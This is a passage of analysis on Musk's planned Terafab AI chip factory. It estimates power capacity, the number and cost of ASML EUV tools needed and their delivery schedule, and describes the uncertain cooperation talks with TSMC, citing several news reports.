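Memory would limit the total to about 49 gigawatts a year. At the higher estimate of each Rubin GPU's power use, the same wafers would be enough for about 86 gigawatts. Musk says the chips for space will run hotter, which would raise the power per wafer, but going from 86 gigawatts to a terawatt would take more than a tenfold increase.

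At 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt, 49 gigawatts would need about 170 tools, more than ASML plans to make in 2028. The tools would cost $50 billion to $70 billion, while the project's initial investment is $16.8 billion. Analysts have estimated a total cost of up to $300 billion, according to HotHardware's *Elon Musk Says Terafab Mega AI Chip Factory Will Be The Largest*. A full terawatt would need 3,500 tools, which would take ASML 32 years to make at its planned 2028 rate. If faster tools cut the requirement to 2.2 per gigawatt, it would still take 20 years.

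Musk says ASML and other suppliers have sped up deliveries to Terafab. In March, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon expected a new customer to wait a couple of years for an EUV tool (Jacobs, 2026, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*). Delivery in mid-2027 would therefore be fairly quick. The tool may arrive before the building is ready, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Terafab will reportedly receive its first ASML EUV tool in mid-2027*. Suppliers and analysts doubt both the schedule and the demand for so many chips (Hsiao, 2026, *Musk's Terafab reportedly targets memory output on par with Samsung's DRAM capacity*).

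In October, Terafab and TSMC were still discussing whether to work together, but they hadn't agreed on who would run the machines. Musk said TSMC could sublease part of Terafab "but nothing more than that." C.C. Wei replied that TSMC would have to run any fab it took part in, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026).
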